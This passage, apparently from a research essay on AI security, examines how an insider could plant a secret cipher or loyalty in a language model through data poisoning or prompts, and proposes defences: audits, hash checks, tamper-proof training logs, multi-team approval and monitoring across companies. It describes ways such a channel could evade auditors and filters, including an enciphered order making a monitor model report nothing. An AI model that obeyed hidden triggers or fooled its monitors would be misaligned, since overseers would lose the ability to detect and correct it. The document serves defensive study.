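Rare use also makes a channel hard to catch. An engineer might send only two enciphered orders a year, which would give auditors much less behaviour to study than a model that constantly favours one person. NDTV reported in February 2026 that Anthropic expects backdoors from deliberate data poisoning "to be especially difficult to catch". Auditors looking for a loyalty can at least start with a list of plausible principals, but they may also have to guess what activates it. Testing 100 principals under 100 conditions,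 with the 20 automated audits per combination that Lamerton and Roger suggest, would take 200,000 audits.

### Securing the training pipeline

Davidson groups research on defences into three plans, according to how well a company secures its models. The last row of the table shows how the three plans apply to a cipher.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
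| Protection against swapping the deployed model or its prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |
| What happens to a planted cipher | The encoded examples stay on record | Auditors have to find it without examples | The model that knows it may never be audited |

In January 2026 Davidson suspected that frontier companies were still at Plan C. An insider at such a company could train a copy of the model in private and replace the one that had passed its audits, so they wouldn't need to get encoded examples past any filter.

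A company can prevent this kind of swap with hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and with a good hash function, any change to the file will almost certainly change the string. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the hash of the model in service with that of the approved version. This would expose a swapped-in ciphered copy, but not a cipher that was already in the approved version. This comparison also doesn't work well during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed version to check against.

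A tamper-proof record of the training data is the strongest safeguard against a cipher taught during the company's own training. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storage that nobody can overwrite, a log of every change and a record of where each example came from. If auditors later became suspicious, they would have the encoded examples to examine, and the log might show who added them.

Planting a cipher would probably also take much more data than planting a simple backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much poisoned text an attacker would need if filters removed 99.9% of it. They start from experiments in which 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, were enough to plant such a backdoor. The attacker would need a thousand times as much, about 287 million tokens, but this is only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. Li and colleagues used 32.8 million tokens to teach their smaller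 models a cipher, so the same calculation gives 32.8 billion tokens, or about 0.03%. A frontier model might need more or less, but a difference of over a hundredfold suggests that a cipher would be much harder to get past the same filter.

Scrambled letters would also be easier to filter than most poisoned text, though a scheme that hides messages in ordinary prose might not be. Banerjee and Aarne cite *Phantom Transfer*, in which a language model failed to remove the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack. They recommend testing filters by planting known bad examples and checking that the filters remove them. To test for ciphered instructions, the planted examples should include several kinds of encoding.

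Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, found that newer frontier models can learn a cipher from the prompt. A cipher taught this way would leave nothing in the training data, so the company should also check its prompts and conversation logs for attempts to teach one.

### Rules for executives and independent tools

Technical records are of little use if a senior manager can order someone to delete them. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends security that is "robust against senior executives". In practice, this means no single person, whatever their rank, should be able to change the training data, deploy a model or edit its system prompt. *Secretly loyal AIs* suggests approval from several independent teams, outside audits of deployment decisions and an approval record that nobody can alter. It also recommends letting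 safety staff read the system prompt and its history. They might not understand an enciphered line, but they could ask who added it.

These rules wouldn't catch a cipher by themselves, because three managers can approve a dataset that none of them can read. The approval has to include an explanation of every encoding in the data, with the key, so that someone can check what the examples teach. If the explanation is unconvincing, the reviewers need the power to stop the training even if the chief executive objects.

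Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing knowledge of the data filters among teams, so that an insider can't design data to get past all of them. They acknowledge that this slows work and gives more power to the few people who know the whole system. If those people are executives, the rule could make the insider problem worse.

Companies often use one language model to monitor another, and Davidson warns that an insider could use a password to take over the monitors as well. The same could happen with a cipher if the monitor was built from a model that had learned it. An enciphered instruction to report nothing would look meaningless to the staff, but the monitor might obey it. A monitor from another company wouldn't have been trained on the cipher, so it would be less likely to follow the instruction. But it couldn't read the instruction either, so it would have to flag unexplained text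 or detect suspicious actions.

An outside evaluator with access to the weights could also use the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, which trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary text. The reference model doesn't learn hidden behaviours that ordinary text never activates, so the two models' activations differ sharply on prompts close to the trigger. The method might expose a cipher if the evaluator's test prompts included enough scrambled text, though the differences would have to stand out from those that any strange text causes. In the paper, an attacker who tried to hide the differences between the models also weakened the hidden behaviour.

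Davidson also suggests that a company that suspects a password but doesn't know it could train several of its own into the model, then train them out and hope that the unknown one disappears too. A company could try this with ciphers. Training a model to refuse in one cipher works for that cipher, but nobody seems to have tested whether the refusal carries over to a cipher the defenders don't know.

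### Buying from several companies

A government department can't do much about security inside an AI company, but it can avoid relying on a single company. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. An insider at one company would probably not have access to the other companies' models, so those models would not have learned the insider's cipher.

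This would limit the damage from a ciphered channel more reliably than it would reveal one. If one assistant booked a room every Tuesday, another company's model could compare the bookings with the staff's requests and find that nobody had asked for the room, but it couldn't read the order that caused the booking. It might also miss subtler help, such as a report that slightly favoured one supplier, because honest models can also disagree about which supplier is better. The checking model would need access to the same records and enough skill to judge the work, which is harder to achieve if one company's models are far ahead of the others.
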